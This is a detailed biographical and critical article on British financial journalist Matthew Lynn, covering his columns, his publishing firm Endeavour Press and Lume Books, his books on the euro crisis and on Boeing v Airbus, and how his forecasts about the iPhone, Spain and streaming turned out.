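# Matthew Lynn: British financial journalist, columnist and author

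## Who is Matthew Lynn, and where has he worked?

Matthew Lynn (born 1962) is a British financial journalist who writes opinion columns about companies, markets and government economic policy. They appear mainly in two right-leaning publications, the national newspaper The Daily Telegraph and the political weekly The Spectator, and in MoneyWeek, a weekly for people who manage their own savings. He has also written business books and thrillers, and for about a decade he owned or part-owned a publishing company.

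Lynn's columns have readers partly because he writes so many. The Spectator Australia's list of his work, *Matthew Lynn*, has 25 pieces dated between 20 February and 17 July 2026, which is more than one a week, not counting anything he wrote for MoneyWeek or the Telegraph. He also responds quickly to news. President Trump announced sweeping import tariffs on 2 April 2025, and in a column the next day, listed first on The Spectator's archive page *Matthew Lynn*, Lynn wrote that there was "no logic" to them.

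The columns are easy to follow for someone who has never opened a set of company accounts. Many start with short sentences stating what other people believe or promised, then argue against it. An early 2021 piece on Barclays and Brexit, also in The Spectator, opens with "The bankers would all move to Frankfurt", continues with similar claims about hedge funds and lawyers, and then presents them all as things people had merely assumed. The reader gets a definite answer in a few minutes, which a news report on the same event seldom offers.

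### From reporter to columnist

Lynn grew up in Exeter and Dublin and went to Balliol College, Oxford. He started in journalism at Financial Adviser, a trade paper for people who sell and advise on pensions, insurance and investments. He then worked in Hong Kong for Asiaweek, a now-closed English-language news magazine about Asia, and after that for Business, a British magazine about companies and the people who run them. The exact dates of these jobs are unclear, but all three were before 1991.

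That year he joined The Sunday Times, one of Britain's biggest Sunday newspapers, and stayed until 2000. He was a business reporter for most of that time, and in the last three years he wrote a column of profiles.

Reporters and columnists do different work and should be judged differently. A business reporter reads a company's accounts, rings the company, its rivals and the analysts who follow it, and writes up what they tell him, with names attached and his own opinion left out. A columnist mostly starts from facts that reporters have already published and argues about what they mean or what will happen next. Newspapers print a correction when a reporter gets a takeover price wrong, but not when a columnist's forecast fails. A profile column falls between the two, since the writer researches one business figure and then passes judgement.

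Lynn moved to full-time opinion writing at Bloomberg News, where he was a columnist from 1999 to 2011, overlapping for a while with The Sunday Times. Bloomberg, an American company, sells financial data to banks, traders and fund managers through its own terminals. Its news service goes to the same customers, so his readers there were largely professionals, but other newspapers also bought his columns. MoneyWeek's author page, *Matthew Lynn*, lists the Telegraph, Die Welt in Germany, the Sydney Morning Herald, the South China Morning Post and the Miami Herald among them. In a 2007 Bloomberg column, he wrote that Apple's new iPhone had little chance of a lasting effect on its industry. He also wrote for Sunday Business, a British weekly newspaper, and was an associate editor of Spectator Business, an offshoot of The Spectator.

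The MoneyWeek biography still describes him as a Bloomberg columnist, about fifteen years after he stopped being one, but it is right that he spent ten years on the business pages of The Sunday Times. He has written a weekly column for MoneyWeek since 2009. Its readers are private investors, so his columns there tend to end with a more practical question, such as whether a share or a country's bonds are worth holding.

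From June 2011 until 2015, Lynn wrote "London Eye", a weekly column for MarketWatch, a financial news website then under the Wall Street Journal's brand. His job was to explain Europe to the site's mostly American audience of ordinary investors during the worst years of the euro area's debt crisis. It is less clear when he became a regular Telegraph columnist, rather than one whose Bloomberg pieces the paper bought in, but The Spectator was introducing him as a Daily Telegraph columnist by early 2021.

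Editors usually write the headlines for columns, and they want something short enough to fit and strong enough to make people click, so a headline can be blunter than the argument below it. MoneyWeek headed one of Lynn's columns on the "mansion tax", a surcharge on expensive homes that Rachel Reeves announced as chancellor in 2025, with the prediction that the tax would be "a disaster". According to the milder summary underneath, the tax will bring in very little money and will be so awkward to administer that it will probably prove unworkable. The summary is the fairer claim to check when judging later whether Lynn was right. MoneyWeek labels some of his pieces "Opinion" and puts other headlines in quotation marks, so that readers can see whose view they are getting.

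### Strategy Economics

In 2012 Lynn was chief executive of Strategy Economics alongside his journalism. *Matthew Lynn*, a guest biography from the Californian public radio station KCRW, describes the company as a London-based business consulting firm. HuffPost gave him the same title in an undated contributor note.

In *Why Spain could jump queue and be first to leave the euro*, Hamish McRae, an economics columnist at The Independent, summarised a paper that Lynn wrote at Strategy Economics in 2012. It gave six reasons to expect Spain to leave the currency union before Greece did. The main one was size. Support worth 10 per cent of a year's national output would cost €23bn for Greece and €110bn for Spain, so the rest of the euro area could afford to rescue Greece but not Spain. Spaniards had also tired of austerity before it had properly begun. Spain had healthy export industries, including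 cars, and growing markets in Latin America, which made life outside the euro less frightening. It was politically secure enough not to need the reassurance that membership gave Greece or Ireland. And some mainstream Spanish economists were already arguing in public for a return to the peseta.

McRae thought this deserved attention whether or not it proved right, and agreed that Spain had good reason to blame the euro area's low interest rates for its property bubble. He had expected Greece to leave the euro first, but neither country left.

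Other journalists also reported on the paper. Barry Popik's *Spexit (Spain/Spanish + exit)*, an entry in an online collection of word histories, quotes part of a 30 May 2012 report by the business channel CNBC, whose headline called Lynn an "analyst". On the same day, MarketWatch published his column "6 reasons Spain will leave the euro first". The paper and the column may well have been nearly the same text. Either way, the same argument appeared both as a consultancy's research and as a journalist's opinion, and the first description sounds weightier.

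It is not known who paid Strategy Economics, or for what. There is no known client list or company record, and the Spanish paper is the only work of its that other people discussed in any detail. The title of chief executive isn't good evidence of a large advisory business.

### Endeavour Press and Lume Books

Lynn co-founded Endeavour Press, the predecessor of the better-known Endeavour Media, with the publicist Richard Foreman. The Bookseller, the trade magazine of British publishing, dates the founding to 2012, but Beattie's Book Blog's *With its emphasis on volume and hard-to-find titles, the small publisher actually* (2013) puts it around 2011, after Lynn's own publishers were reluctant to let him publish a short e-book to promote one of his novels. He found he could easily do it himself and thought there might be a business in it.

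Endeavour depended on low costs and many titles. Two-thirds of its list were out-of-print books, such as one by the historian A J P Taylor on the causes of the First World War. It sent editing and cover design to outside contractors, spent little on publicity and in 2013 published eight titles a week. It launched an e-book cheaply, waited for it to enter Amazon's bestseller charts, and then raised the price, though never above £2.99. According to Beattie's Book Blog, authors received 25 per cent of the cover price, while most publishers paid 25 per cent of their revenue after the retailer's cut. If the retailer kept 30 per cent of the price of a £2 e-book, the author would receive 50p instead of 35p.

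Endeavour sold about 1.5 million books through Amazon's Kindle store for £2.2m in the year to October 2016, The Bookseller reported when the firm announced a print imprint. By then the firm was issuing 25 digital titles a week from an office of eight people. Lynn told the magazine that the e-book market was still growing "very fast", citing his own firm's digital sales, which had doubled in a year. The magazine, using data from the five largest publishers, estimated that the whole British market had fallen by 5.1 per cent. Both claims could be true if small publishers were taking readers from big ones.

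The partners then fell out, and Endeavour Press entered voluntary liquidation on 31 January 2018. Lynn blamed "irreconcilable differences between the shareholders on how to run a company responsibly". The company was solvent. The directors undertook to pay all its debts within 12 months, and authors got their rights back. Foreman told The Bookseller that he had tried to save the firm and chosen to wind it up to protect his own interests and those of various agents and authors. Lynn's new company, Endeavour Media, quickly re-signed 515 of Endeavour Press's authors, more than half the list, while Foreman's Sharpe Books secured 50.

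Endeavour Media carried on much as before and became Lume Books in March 2020, by which time Rebecca Souster was chief executive. The Bookseller then put the company's turnover at just over £1m, up from £700,000 in its first year, with ten staff and a catalogue of 850 authors. (A year earlier, The Bookseller had attributed to Lynn a figure of £1.2m for annual sales, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures unless he was counting something different.) Lynn sold the company to Joffe Books, a larger independent publisher, for an undisclosed sum. Joffe Books dates the purchase to 2023, and The Bookseller reported that the list had reached about 5,000 titles. Joffe Books has since reissued some of Lynn's own thrillers.

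Unlike many business columnists, Lynn has employed people and depended on one enormous customer. In 2019 he complained that Audible, Amazon's audiobook service, seemed to have a "stranglehold" on its market and could squeeze out small publishers. He was speaking as a supplier, and the complaint was unusual for him because he generally trusts markets to correct themselves.

### The outlook behind the columns

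Lynn's views on economic policy are consistent enough that regular readers can often predict his position on a subject. He favours low taxes and light regulation, doubts that the state invests or runs things well, and has little faith in the European Union.

Tax is the most frequent theme. In The Spectator Australia's list for 2026, he opposes a windfall tax on banks (6 May), calls for stamp duty, a tax on buying property, to be abolished (9 June), and warns that a wealth tax would backfire on Andy Burnham (17 July), who became prime minister that year. Nine of the 25 headlines name Rachel Reeves, few of them approvingly. He takes the same line on regulation. When Burnham proposed that every job advert should publish a salary, Lynn argued in MoneyWeek that businesses needed no more burdens of that kind. In March 2026 he was equally unpersuaded by the Green party leader Zack Polanski, who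 wanted to tax billionaires and nationalise the utilities. When Burnham promised to devolve power from London, Lynn replied that it should go to consumers, not mayors.

His scepticism about the EU goes back much further. In early 2021 he repeatedly criticised its slow start in buying Covid-19 vaccines, in columns for The Spectator that likened the episode to the euro crisis. The complaint had substance, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, admitted mistakes to the European Parliament, but one column's headline, that the EU was "fatally undermined", was a much stronger claim. In the second half of 2026 he was still arguing that Britain should not reopen the Brexit question, and that it had more to gain from the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries, than from closer ties with Brussels.

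These opinions suit the Telegraph and The Spectator, many of whose readers share them, but Lynn does not side with the right everywhere. He attacked Trump's tariffs in April 2025 because he supports free trade, and he has since criticised Trump's attempts to talk down the price of oil during the war with Iran.

He does not always side with the market, either. On 25 June 2026 he wrote in The Spectator that Britain could not afford to lose easyJet, the low-cost airline, and in MoneyWeek he argued that the company should not pass to foreign investors. A strict free-marketeer would let the shareholders sell to the highest bidder. He seems worried here about the number of large companies leaving Britain or its stock market. The same worry recurs in his columns on the London Stock Exchange, where he regretted losing the fashion retailer Shein's listing and urged the country to win that of Revolut,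 a digital bank.

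## What do his books argue, and how were they received?

As a young journalist, Lynn wrote two books about business rivalries, first between Merck and Glaxo and then between Boeing and Airbus. Both are mostly reporting. After the 2008 financial crisis he wrote two more, *Bust* and *The Long Depression*, in which he made forecasts about the euro and the world economy, most of which can now be checked.

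### Drug makers and aircraft makers

Heinemann published *The Billion-Dollar Battle: Merck v Glaxo* in 1991. Lynn interviewed both chief executives, Roy Vagelos of the American company Merck and Sir Paul Girolami of Britain's Glaxo, and argued that their personalities shaped their firms. According to *How images can break or make corporations*, a 1993 review on India Environment Portal, Glaxo grew by selling one product very hard, while Merck built up goodwill and a range of medicines. Glaxo's great success was Zantac, an ulcer drug that outsold a rival's earlier one. Depending on one product became a problem as Zantac's patents neared their end, and Glaxo bought another drug company, Wellcome, in 1995.

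Peter Chambers reviewed the book for Management Today in January 1992 under the headline "Mixing heroes and villains", which suggests that he too noticed the emphasis on personalities. World of Books' *The Billion Dollar Battle* reproduces the publisher's blurb, which put the drug industry's sales at $120bn a year and carelessly called it bigger than the car industry, when General Motors alone sold about that much.

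Sources disagree about the date of *Birds of Prey: Boeing v Airbus* because its first British and American editions came out in different years. A listing by the German bookseller Schweitzer dates the British edition to 24 April 1995. Four Walls Eight Windows published a revised American edition in March 1997. The publisher's name is sometimes mistakenly listed as the title of another book by Lynn.

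Europeans built some of the earliest passenger jets, but American firms won most of the orders. In response, France and its partners set up Airbus in 1970, within months of Boeing's first delivery of a 747. According to Kirkus Reviews' (1997) summary of Lynn's account, Airbus built the A300 to fill a gap in the market for a wide, medium-range aircraft. European governments then used diplomatic influence to win orders in Asia and the Middle East. To get into the American market, Airbus let Eastern Air Lines fly four A300s for six months before it had to pay for any.

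Politicians did much of the selling for both Boeing and Airbus. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Birds of Prey* (1997), Lynn portrayed Bill Clinton as Boeing's chief salesman abroad in the 1990s. He credited François Mitterrand with pushing Margaret Thatcher and Helmut Kohl in 1984 to back the A320, Airbus's competitor to the Boeing 737.

The two sides argued most about launch aid, which is a government loan to develop a new aircraft that the maker repays only from sales of that aircraft. Suppose governments lend €1bn and collect €2m on each aircraft delivered. Ignoring interest, the maker repays the loan after 500 deliveries. If it sells only 100, taxpayers get back €200m and lose the rest. A bank would charge a lot to take that risk, or refuse. The Americans therefore called launch aid a subsidy that let Airbus start projects too risky for any private company. The Europeans replied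 that Boeing had benefited for decades from military and space contracts.

A 1992 agreement limited launch aid to a third of a model's development cost, but the dispute continued after the book was published. Both sides brought cases at the World Trade Organization from 2004, and its judges found that each had given unlawful subsidies. The two sides suspended the resulting tariffs in 2021.

Lynn concluded that Boeing faced a much less secure future and that Airbus might one day become an ordinary company answering to shareholders. He was right about both. Airbus became a single company in 2001 and delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time in 2003.

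Reviewers disagreed about the writing. Kirkus Reviews considered the book a workmanlike briefing but found "serviceable prose at best", while Publishers Weekly thought it riveting. Mel D. Lane, in Library Journal, compared its intrigue to that of a spy novel.

### How a country in a currency union can go bust

*Bust* is about sovereign debt, the money that national governments owe, mostly on bonds. Greece got into trouble partly because it overspent and partly because it belonged to a currency union, a group of countries that share one currency and one central bank.

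Before Greece adopted the euro in 2001, investors who lent to its government in drachmas demanded extra interest because the currency might fall. In the mid-1990s, Greece paid well over 10 per cent. The euro removed that risk, and many lenders also assumed that the other members would never let a member default. Prospect's *Europe's Orphan* recounts that Greece could soon borrow on almost the same terms as Germany.

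Cheap loans paid for higher wages, pensions and imports, and Greek pay rose faster than output per worker. According to the Washington Examiner's *Canary in the Union*, unit labour costs (wages per unit of output) rose relative to Germany's by 33 per cent in Greece, 46 per cent in Ireland and 24 per cent in Portugal in the decade before 2008.

With its own currency, Greece could have let the drachma fall by a quarter, which would have brought €133 back to about €100 almost overnight. Imports would have cost more, but exporters could have competed again. Inside the euro, Greek wages and prices had to fall instead. That takes years and puts people out of work, and debts stay the same while the incomes that pay for them shrink.

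In October 2009 a new Greek government admitted that the year's deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported, and the final figure was about 15 per cent of national output. Alarmed investors sold Greek bonds, so prices fell and the bond yield, the yearly return to a buyer at the current price, rose. A government has to match that yield when it sells new bonds, and it can't put off selling them because it needs new loans to repay old ones. Greece, unlike Britain or the United States, had no central bank it could rely on to buy its bonds in a panic.

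In round numbers, Greece had €300bn of debt in 2009 and yearly output of €240bn, so its debt was 125 per cent of output. The table shows what happens over one year if the government balances its budget apart from interest and borrows to pay the interest.

| Conditions | Debt after a year | Output after a year | Debt as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output grows 4%, interest rate 4% | €312bn | €250bn | 125% |
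| Output shrinks 5%, interest rate 4% | €312bn | €228bn | 137% |
| Output shrinks 5%, interest rate 8% | €324bn | €228bn | 142% |

In the middle case, the burden grows by 12 percentage points with no extra spending and no rise in the interest rate. The 8 per cent case exaggerates the speed, since a higher rate applies only to newly sold bonds. But Greece also had a budget deficit, before interest, of about 10 per cent of output, which added about another €24bn in a year. Cutting that deficit quickly meant lower spending and higher taxes, which shrank output further.

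### *Bust* and the end of the euro

Bloomberg Press published *Bust: Greece, the Euro and the Sovereign Debt Crisis* at the end of 2010. Schweitzer dates the e-book to November and the hardback to 17 December, while Past Forward's *Bust* gives 13 December. The literary agency's page, A.M. Heath's *Bust*, gives March 2011. Reviews had appeared by January, so March can't be the first publication, but it may be the date for another market.

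Lynn starts in Athens on May Day 2010, with riot police in the streets and officials finishing the first rescue package. He is hard on Greece, and said in a question-and-answer piece on the bookselling site Margins that it "lied and cheated its way into the euro". The Financial Times review, which the American bookshop Powell's quotes, cited his evidence that from 1997 Greece had understated its budget deficit by an average of 2.1 percentage points a year. That was a large gap, because countries joining the euro were supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of output.

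Yet he didn't think Greece was the underlying cause. According to The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, he ended by comparing Greece to Lehman Brothers, the American bank that failed in 2008. He saw both as flashpoints, without which the crisis "would have simply exploded somewhere else". He argued that consumers had borrowed too much through the banks, and governments had then borrowed too much through the bond markets, partly to rescue those banks.

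Lynn's argument about government extravagance explains less of the euro crisis than it seems to. Spain and Ireland ran budget surpluses just before 2008 and had less debt than Germany relative to output, but both later needed help. Britain, Japan and the United States ran large deficits and went on borrowing cheaply. The countries in trouble all borrowed in a currency they didn't control. Lynn also wrote at length about the faults in the euro's design, and that part of his diagnosis holds up better.

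He predicted that the euro was finished. He thought the rescue was a disaster and said it would have been better to let Greece go bust. He wanted the whole currency broken up rather than have Germany leave alone. In the Margins interview he gave a timeframe: "It might be three years, maybe five, maybe ten." He also expected that there would be no further schemes for European integration, that a flight into the dollar would be followed by a search for something to replace it, and that governments in rich countries would stop living beyond their means.

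Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist at Princeton, reviewed *Bust* in Foreign Affairs in 2011. He called it "a sensible midterm report", but thought Lynn had captured the conventional pessimism of May 2010, when his reporting stopped. Moravcsik wrote that financial journalism goes through booms and busts just as markets do, and that European governments had worked harder after May 2010 to stabilise the system because it was in their economic interest.

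Moravcsik was right about the governments' motives, but he spoke too soon about the improvement. By July 2011 European leaders were holding an emergency summit on another package for Greece. Moravcsik later came to share much of Lynn's distrust of the currency. In *Europe After the Crisis* (2012), he blamed imbalances within the single currency more than spendthrift governments. In *Europe's Ugly Future* (2016), published in Foreign Affairs, he described adopting the euro as a costly blunder comparable to America's war in Iraq. But he also called the blunder "seemingly irreversible", which is nearly the opposite of expecting the currency to fall apart.

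Other reviewers mostly liked the book. E. L. Whalen wrote in Choice, which advises American academic libraries on what to buy, that books on international finance are rarely "an exciting, gripping read", apparently meaning that this one was. The online bookshop Fishpond's listing quotes Spear's as praising a "cogent analysis" with "a keen polemical edge". The publisher chose the press quotations in that listing, and another came from The Spectator, to which Lynn already contributed.

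### What happened to Greece and the euro

The last of Lynn's three deadlines passed at the end of 2020, and no country has left the euro. Sixteen countries used it when he was writing, and Bulgaria became the twenty-first in January 2026.

He was right, however, that the first rescue would fail. In May 2010 the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent Greece €110bn. Over a weekend that month, according to Prospect, leaders put together a further €750bn to stop the panic spreading. Greece still could not repay its private lenders in full, and in March 2012 they exchanged about €200bn of bonds for new ones with a face value 53.5 per cent lower.

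By then, official loans had already repaid many private lenders. Credit Slips' *Paul Blustein's Laid Low, and Some Musings on the Next Crisis* (2017) criticises the delay because debt that private investors had held, and that would have been fairly easy to restructure, ended up with European taxpayers.

Lynn's advice in 2010 to let Greece default therefore looks better than his forecast. Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times columnist whose book *Europe's Orphan* is largely a defence of the euro, also thought governments were wrong to refuse a write-down that year. But Sandbu saw that a country could default and keep the currency, as Greece went on to do, while Lynn treated the failure of the rescue and the end of the euro as almost the same event.

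He also underestimated how far governments and the European Central Bank would go to keep the euro together. In July 2012 the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve it, and the bank soon offered to buy the bonds of troubled members that accepted its conditions. Yields on those bonds fell before it had bought any under the new scheme. Leaving was also frightening, because savers who expect a new and weaker currency will empty their bank accounts first, and a country's existing euro debts become harder to pay afterwards. Walker (2016), in *The Firefighter’s Lament*, called the euro "an unhappy marriage with prohibitive divorce costs". Greece came close to leaving in 2015, when voters rejected its creditors' terms in a referendum, but the government accepted a third loan a few weeks later.

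Staying did severe damage to the Greek economy. Output fell by about a quarter, and unemployment peaked at more than 27 per cent. The economy has partly recovered since the last rescue programme ended in August 2018. Government debt fell from more than 200 per cent of output in 2020 to around 150 per cent in 2024, and the main rating agencies again rate Greek bonds as fairly safe, but output was still below its 2008 level.

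Lynn returned to the subject in a 2026 column for MoneyWeek, writing that Greece had taken a decade to recover and that other European countries should learn from this. His estimate of a decade is reasonable, but Greece recovered inside the euro, which he had expected to unravel, and with the help of loans he had opposed. He now considers France at risk and has told MoneyWeek's readers to prepare for a bailout there.

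His other forecasts in *Bust* did worse. European governments created a permanent rescue fund and gave the central bank supervision of the largest banks, and in 2020 they agreed to borrow jointly on a large scale for the first time. The dollar is still the world's main reserve currency. Government debt in the United States, Britain and France is higher relative to output than in 2010, so the age of overspending he said was over has continued.

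### *The Long Depression*

A year after *Bust*, Lynn published a short e-book, *The Long Depression: The Slump of 2008 to 2031*, through his own firm, Endeavour Press. In 1873 the Vienna stock market crashed, New York followed, and a period that historians have called the Long Depression lasted until 1896. The title's end date comes from adding the same 23 years to 2008.

Outside the Beltway's *A 25 Year Recession?* quotes the parallels Lynn drew in his MarketWatch column of December 2011. Germany had a new monetary system and was sending cheap money across Europe. Greece had joined an earlier currency union with France and Italy. Governments had deregulated banking, the telegraph spread panic between markets, and the United States was transforming world industry much as China did later. Lume Books' *The Long Depression* lists three shocks that Lynn added from his own time: the end of the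 debt bubble, the decline of the dollar as a reserve currency and the slow collapse of the euro.

Lynn wrote in MarketWatch that the slump would last until 2031 "if" it was anything like the earlier one, but he left out that condition in HuffPost, writing, "This will carry on until 2031."

The comparison is shaky. Lynn wrote in National Review (2012) that output crashed between 1873 and 1896. Prices fell and there were severe slumps, but a reader commenting on Outside the Beltway quoted figures showing that industrial production over those years rose by 40 per cent in Britain and more than doubled in Germany. Many economic historians doubt that the period was one continuous depression, and see a long fall in prices with recessions along the way.

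The period since 2008 has not been a depression either. The American economy grew without a recession from mid-2009 until the pandemic of 2020, its longest expansion on record, and by 2025 it was roughly 40 per cent larger than in 2007 after inflation. As for the three shocks, the dollar and the euro both survived, and governments added to their debts, though Lynn had expected them to stop.

He has a better case if "slump" means disappointing growth. The euro area took until about 2015 to regain its 2008 output, and average pay in Britain, after inflation, took more than a decade to recover. CFA Institute's *The Silent Depression* (2020) pointed out that even in the United States, industrial production rose only 4.1 per cent in the 12 years after December 2007. But industrial production covers only factories, mines and utilities, which are a fairly small part of the American economy, and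 leaves out most of what grew. Lynn's forecast would look good by now if he had predicted two weak decades for Britain and southern Europe instead of a worldwide depression.

### The thrillers

Lynn also wrote novels, sometimes drawing on his knowledge of finance. Simon & Schuster published his financial thriller *The Month of the Leopard* under the name James Harland. Sources give the publication year as either 2001 or 2004. Kirkus called it a "grand adventure for MBAs" and complained that the tension arrived far too late, while Publishers Weekly found the characters flat but the story a page-turner for people who enjoy high finance. As Matt Lynn, he then wrote four books about a group of mercenaries: *Death Force* (2009), *Fire Force* (2010), *Shadow Force* (2011) and *Ice Force* (2012). The News of the World, a popular Sunday newspaper, ranked *Death Force* with the best of Andy McNab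 and Chris Ryan, two former SAS soldiers who dominated that kind of fiction in Britain.

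## How have the predictions in his columns turned out?

Lynn has published well over a thousand columns, and many contain a forecast. Six of them, written between 2007 and 2025, are definite enough to compare with later events. These six were not picked at random, so they can't show how often he is right. The earliest, about the iPhone, is famous because it was wrong, and the websites that preserved it were collecting bad predictions.

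Lynn's forecasts are often hard to check because he doesn't say what would prove them wrong, or by when. In August 2025 he asked in The Spectator whether France was about to trigger the next financial crash, which can't be marked right or wrong because it is a question. Weeks later he wrote that an American rescue of Argentina would prove a mistake, but supporters and opponents of the rescue would judge that differently. He also rarely gives a probability, so readers can't tell a hunch from a near-certainty. His reasons need checking separately from the results, because a poor argument sometimes leads to a correct prediction.

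### The iPhone

Steve Jobs announced the iPhone on 9 January 2007. Within a week, Lynn told Bloomberg's readers that it was "nothing more than a luxury bauble" and would have no long-term effect on the industry. Harry McCracken quoted Lynn's three reasons in Technologizer's *Snap Judgments! The Early iPhone Skepticism* (2010).

The first was that Apple was late to a market that large companies already dominated and would defend. This was sensible given the evidence at the time. Apple had never made a phone, while Nokia had 35 per cent of the world market that October, according to The Marginalian (2007). But the iPhone was closer to a small computer than to a Nokia handset, and Apple had been writing computer software for thirty years.

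Lynn's second reason was that phone makers depended on the networks, which subsidised handsets, and that Apple was bad at working with other companies. He expected Nokia to press networks such as Vodafone not to take the iPhone. He was right about the networks' power, but Apple had announced at the launch that Cingular, the largest American network, would sell the phone. MacDailyNews' *Bloomberg writer* (2007), a post on an Apple news site, also pointed out that Apple had already persuaded the music industry to sell through iTunes.

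Finally, he called the iPhone a defensive product, meant to protect the iPod from phones that played music. Apple had reason to worry, since the iPod brought in nearly half its revenue, but a company's motive for making a product is weak evidence of whether people will want it. His doubts about the price were more justified. The first iPhone cost $499 or $599 even with a two-year contract, and Apple cut the price of the more expensive model by $200 within ten weeks.

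Other well-informed people made the same mistake. Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor known for his theory of how newcomers overtake established companies, predicted in June 2007 that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone, as Fortune (2017) recalled.

Fortune (2008) reported that by October 2008 Apple had shipped 10 million iPhones that year and ranked third in the world by phone revenue. Total iPhone sales passed 500 million by spring 2014 and 3 billion in 2025. In a blog post, Gruber (2012) compared Lynn's column with the latest quarterly results of Nokia and Motorola, the two companies Lynn had said need not worry. Nokia had lost $1.2bn and Motorola $86m. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

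Lynn's advice that it was too early to dump Nokia looked good at first. Its shares rose from about €15 to €28 during 2007, but by mid-2012 they were below €2. In *Mobile, smartphones and hindsight*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans explains the delay by saying that the old phone makers' figures could still look healthy after their strategy had failed, so people who had warned about it could seem wrong.

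Lynn's mistake was about technology. McCracken thought the sceptics had overlooked the phone's web browser and Apple's lead in software. They had also treated the first model as final, though Apple could cut the price and let other companies write apps. Lynn wrote about competitors and contracts and hardly discussed what the phone could do. But his prediction wasn't wishful, since he thought the phone industry was turning into a cosy cartel and was sorry to conclude that Apple wouldn't break it up.

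In 2012 a Network World reporter emailed some of the iPhone sceptics to ask them to explain their predictions, according to MacDailyNews' *Pundits who got it wrong about iPhone explain why* (2012). It is unclear whether the reporter contacted Lynn, who is not known to have admitted he was wrong. Others have, including a columnist in a programmers' magazine published by Microsoft (2014), who called his forecast that the iPhone would crash his "biggest public blunder ever".

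### Spain and the euro

Spain was in serious trouble when MarketWatch published Lynn's *6 reasons Spain will leave the euro first* on 30 May 2012. Lynn noted that unemployment was 24 per cent, the ten-year bond yield was 6.45 per cent and the government had just bailed out Bankia, a large bank. The New Statesman (2012), which cited his six reasons, reported that Spaniards were moving savings to northern Europe. The economist Michael Pettis reached a similar conclusion, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2012) that he was "fairly sure" Spain could not stay in the euro unless Germany left instead.

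Lynn's main reason was that Spain was too big to rescue. Less than two weeks later, the other euro countries offered up to €100bn for its banks, and Spain used about €41bn of it.

That offer didn't calm investors, who feared being repaid in weaker pesetas, and the ten-year yield passed 7.5 per cent in late July. Higher borrowing costs made Spain more likely to leave the euro, which increased the fear. Draghi's promise on 26 July ended this cycle. The European Central Bank can create euros, so Spain's size was no longer decisive. The yield fell to a little over 5 per cent by the end of 2012 and below 2 per cent two years later.

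Lynn was right that Spaniards had tired of austerity. The protest movement he mentioned, the *indignados*, helped produce Podemos, a left-wing party that won a fifth of the vote in 2015. But Podemos didn't campaign to leave the euro. There were signs in 2012 that Spaniards could oppose austerity without opposing the currency. *Italy will be the first to go* (2012), a blog post, cited a poll in which Spaniards with a favourable view of the euro outnumbered those with an unfavourable one by four percentage points. The figure is second-hand, but it doesn't suggest a country about to leave. Some economists did want the peseta back, as Lynn wrote, but no large party took up the idea.

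His other reasons were that Spain had solid export industries, strong links with Latin America and no political need for the euro. These were mostly true, but they meant only that Spain could manage outside the euro, and the same industries could also help it recover inside. Spain's economy grew by more than 3 per cent in 2024, against less than 1 per cent for the euro area. Recovery was slow, though, with unemployment falling from about 27 per cent in 2013 to about 10 per cent only in 2025.

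He was much more accurate about Greece, which he used as a comparison. He wrote that if the Greeks elected a government that rejected the bailout, Europe would find them more money, and that even the left-wing party Syriza wanted to keep the euro. That is close to what happened in 2015, when Syriza was in power.

On Spain, he misjudged the politics more than the economics. He listed what Spain might gain by leaving, assumed that voters would agree, and didn't discuss what the central bank might do to stop it.

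### Streaming and old songs

Shortly after Universal Music listed its shares in September 2021, Lynn warned MoneyWeek's readers in *The content streaming industry is fast turning into a bubble*. He accepted that streaming had made old songs and film franchises more valuable, but he thought buyers were paying too much for content. He believed nearly everyone who wanted a music subscription already had one, and that few would pay much more than the usual £9.99 a month. He suspected that Bob Dylan had sold his songs for $300m because they were worth far less.

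He looked right for a year. Netflix lost subscribers in the first half of 2022. Shares in Disney, Warner, Paramount and Roku also fell, although *Streaming media*, an essay on the film scholar David Bordwell's website, noted that some of these companies were still adding subscribers quickly. The table gives approximate share prices, with Netflix's as they stood before its share split in late 2025.

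| Company | End of September 2021 | End of 2022 | End of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | $610 | $295 | $1,340 |
| Spotify | $225 | $79 | $767 |
| Disney | $169 | $87 | $124 |
| Warner Music | $43 | $35 | $27 |

Anyone who sold Netflix and Spotify shares after reading Lynn avoided heavy losses, but missed much larger gains if they never bought back in. Both companies gained new customers he had doubted existed. Spotify grew from 172 million paying subscribers in autumn 2021 to 263 million at the end of 2024, and Netflix from 214 million to more than 300 million. Both also raised prices, but Spotify's standard British plan had reached only £11.99 by mid-2025, so Lynn's doubt that many people would pay £14.99 hadn't been tested.

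He was more accurate about the price of content. The Ankler, a newsletter about Hollywood, also warned of a bubble, because the number of English-language series released in America each year had risen by 166 per cent since 2009. That number peaked at about 600 in 2022 and fell to 516 in 2023. Hipgnosis, a song fund that Lynn had said was worth £1.7bn, cancelled a dividend in 2023 and then cut the estimated value of its songs. The investment firm Blackstone bought it in 2024 for about £1.3bn.

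Lynn came back to the subject around mid-2025 in *Streaming services are the new magic money tree for investors*. He wrote that Spotify's subscribers would accept price rises without cancelling, and that its shares had more than doubled in a year. He didn't mention that he had once forecast something close to the opposite. He then predicted trouble again, because customers would eventually rebel and performers would demand more money. In 2021 he was right that buyers were overpaying for content, but he underestimated the streaming companies.

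### Russian gas and European chips

Two other MoneyWeek columns from autumn 2021 have held up well. After a jump in gas prices, Lynn told readers to expect slower growth, an industrial recession and what MoneyWeek's summary called "a newly assertive Russia". Russia invaded Ukraine the following February and then cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe, and output in Germany's energy-intensive industries fell by nearly a fifth during 2022. "Assertive" is vague, and Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021, but Lynn correctly linked the gas price to both industry and Russian power.

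The other column, *How the UK can help solve the semiconductor shortage*, was about the EU's planned Chips Act. Ursula von der Leyen wanted Europe to have at least 20 per cent of the world chip market by 2030. Lynn predicted that the plan would fail because officials would move too slowly, choose the wrong technologies and put money where it was politically convenient. He based this on the EU's record, citing its vaccine buying, its ten-year innovation strategy and Quaero, a subsidised European search engine that soon disappeared.

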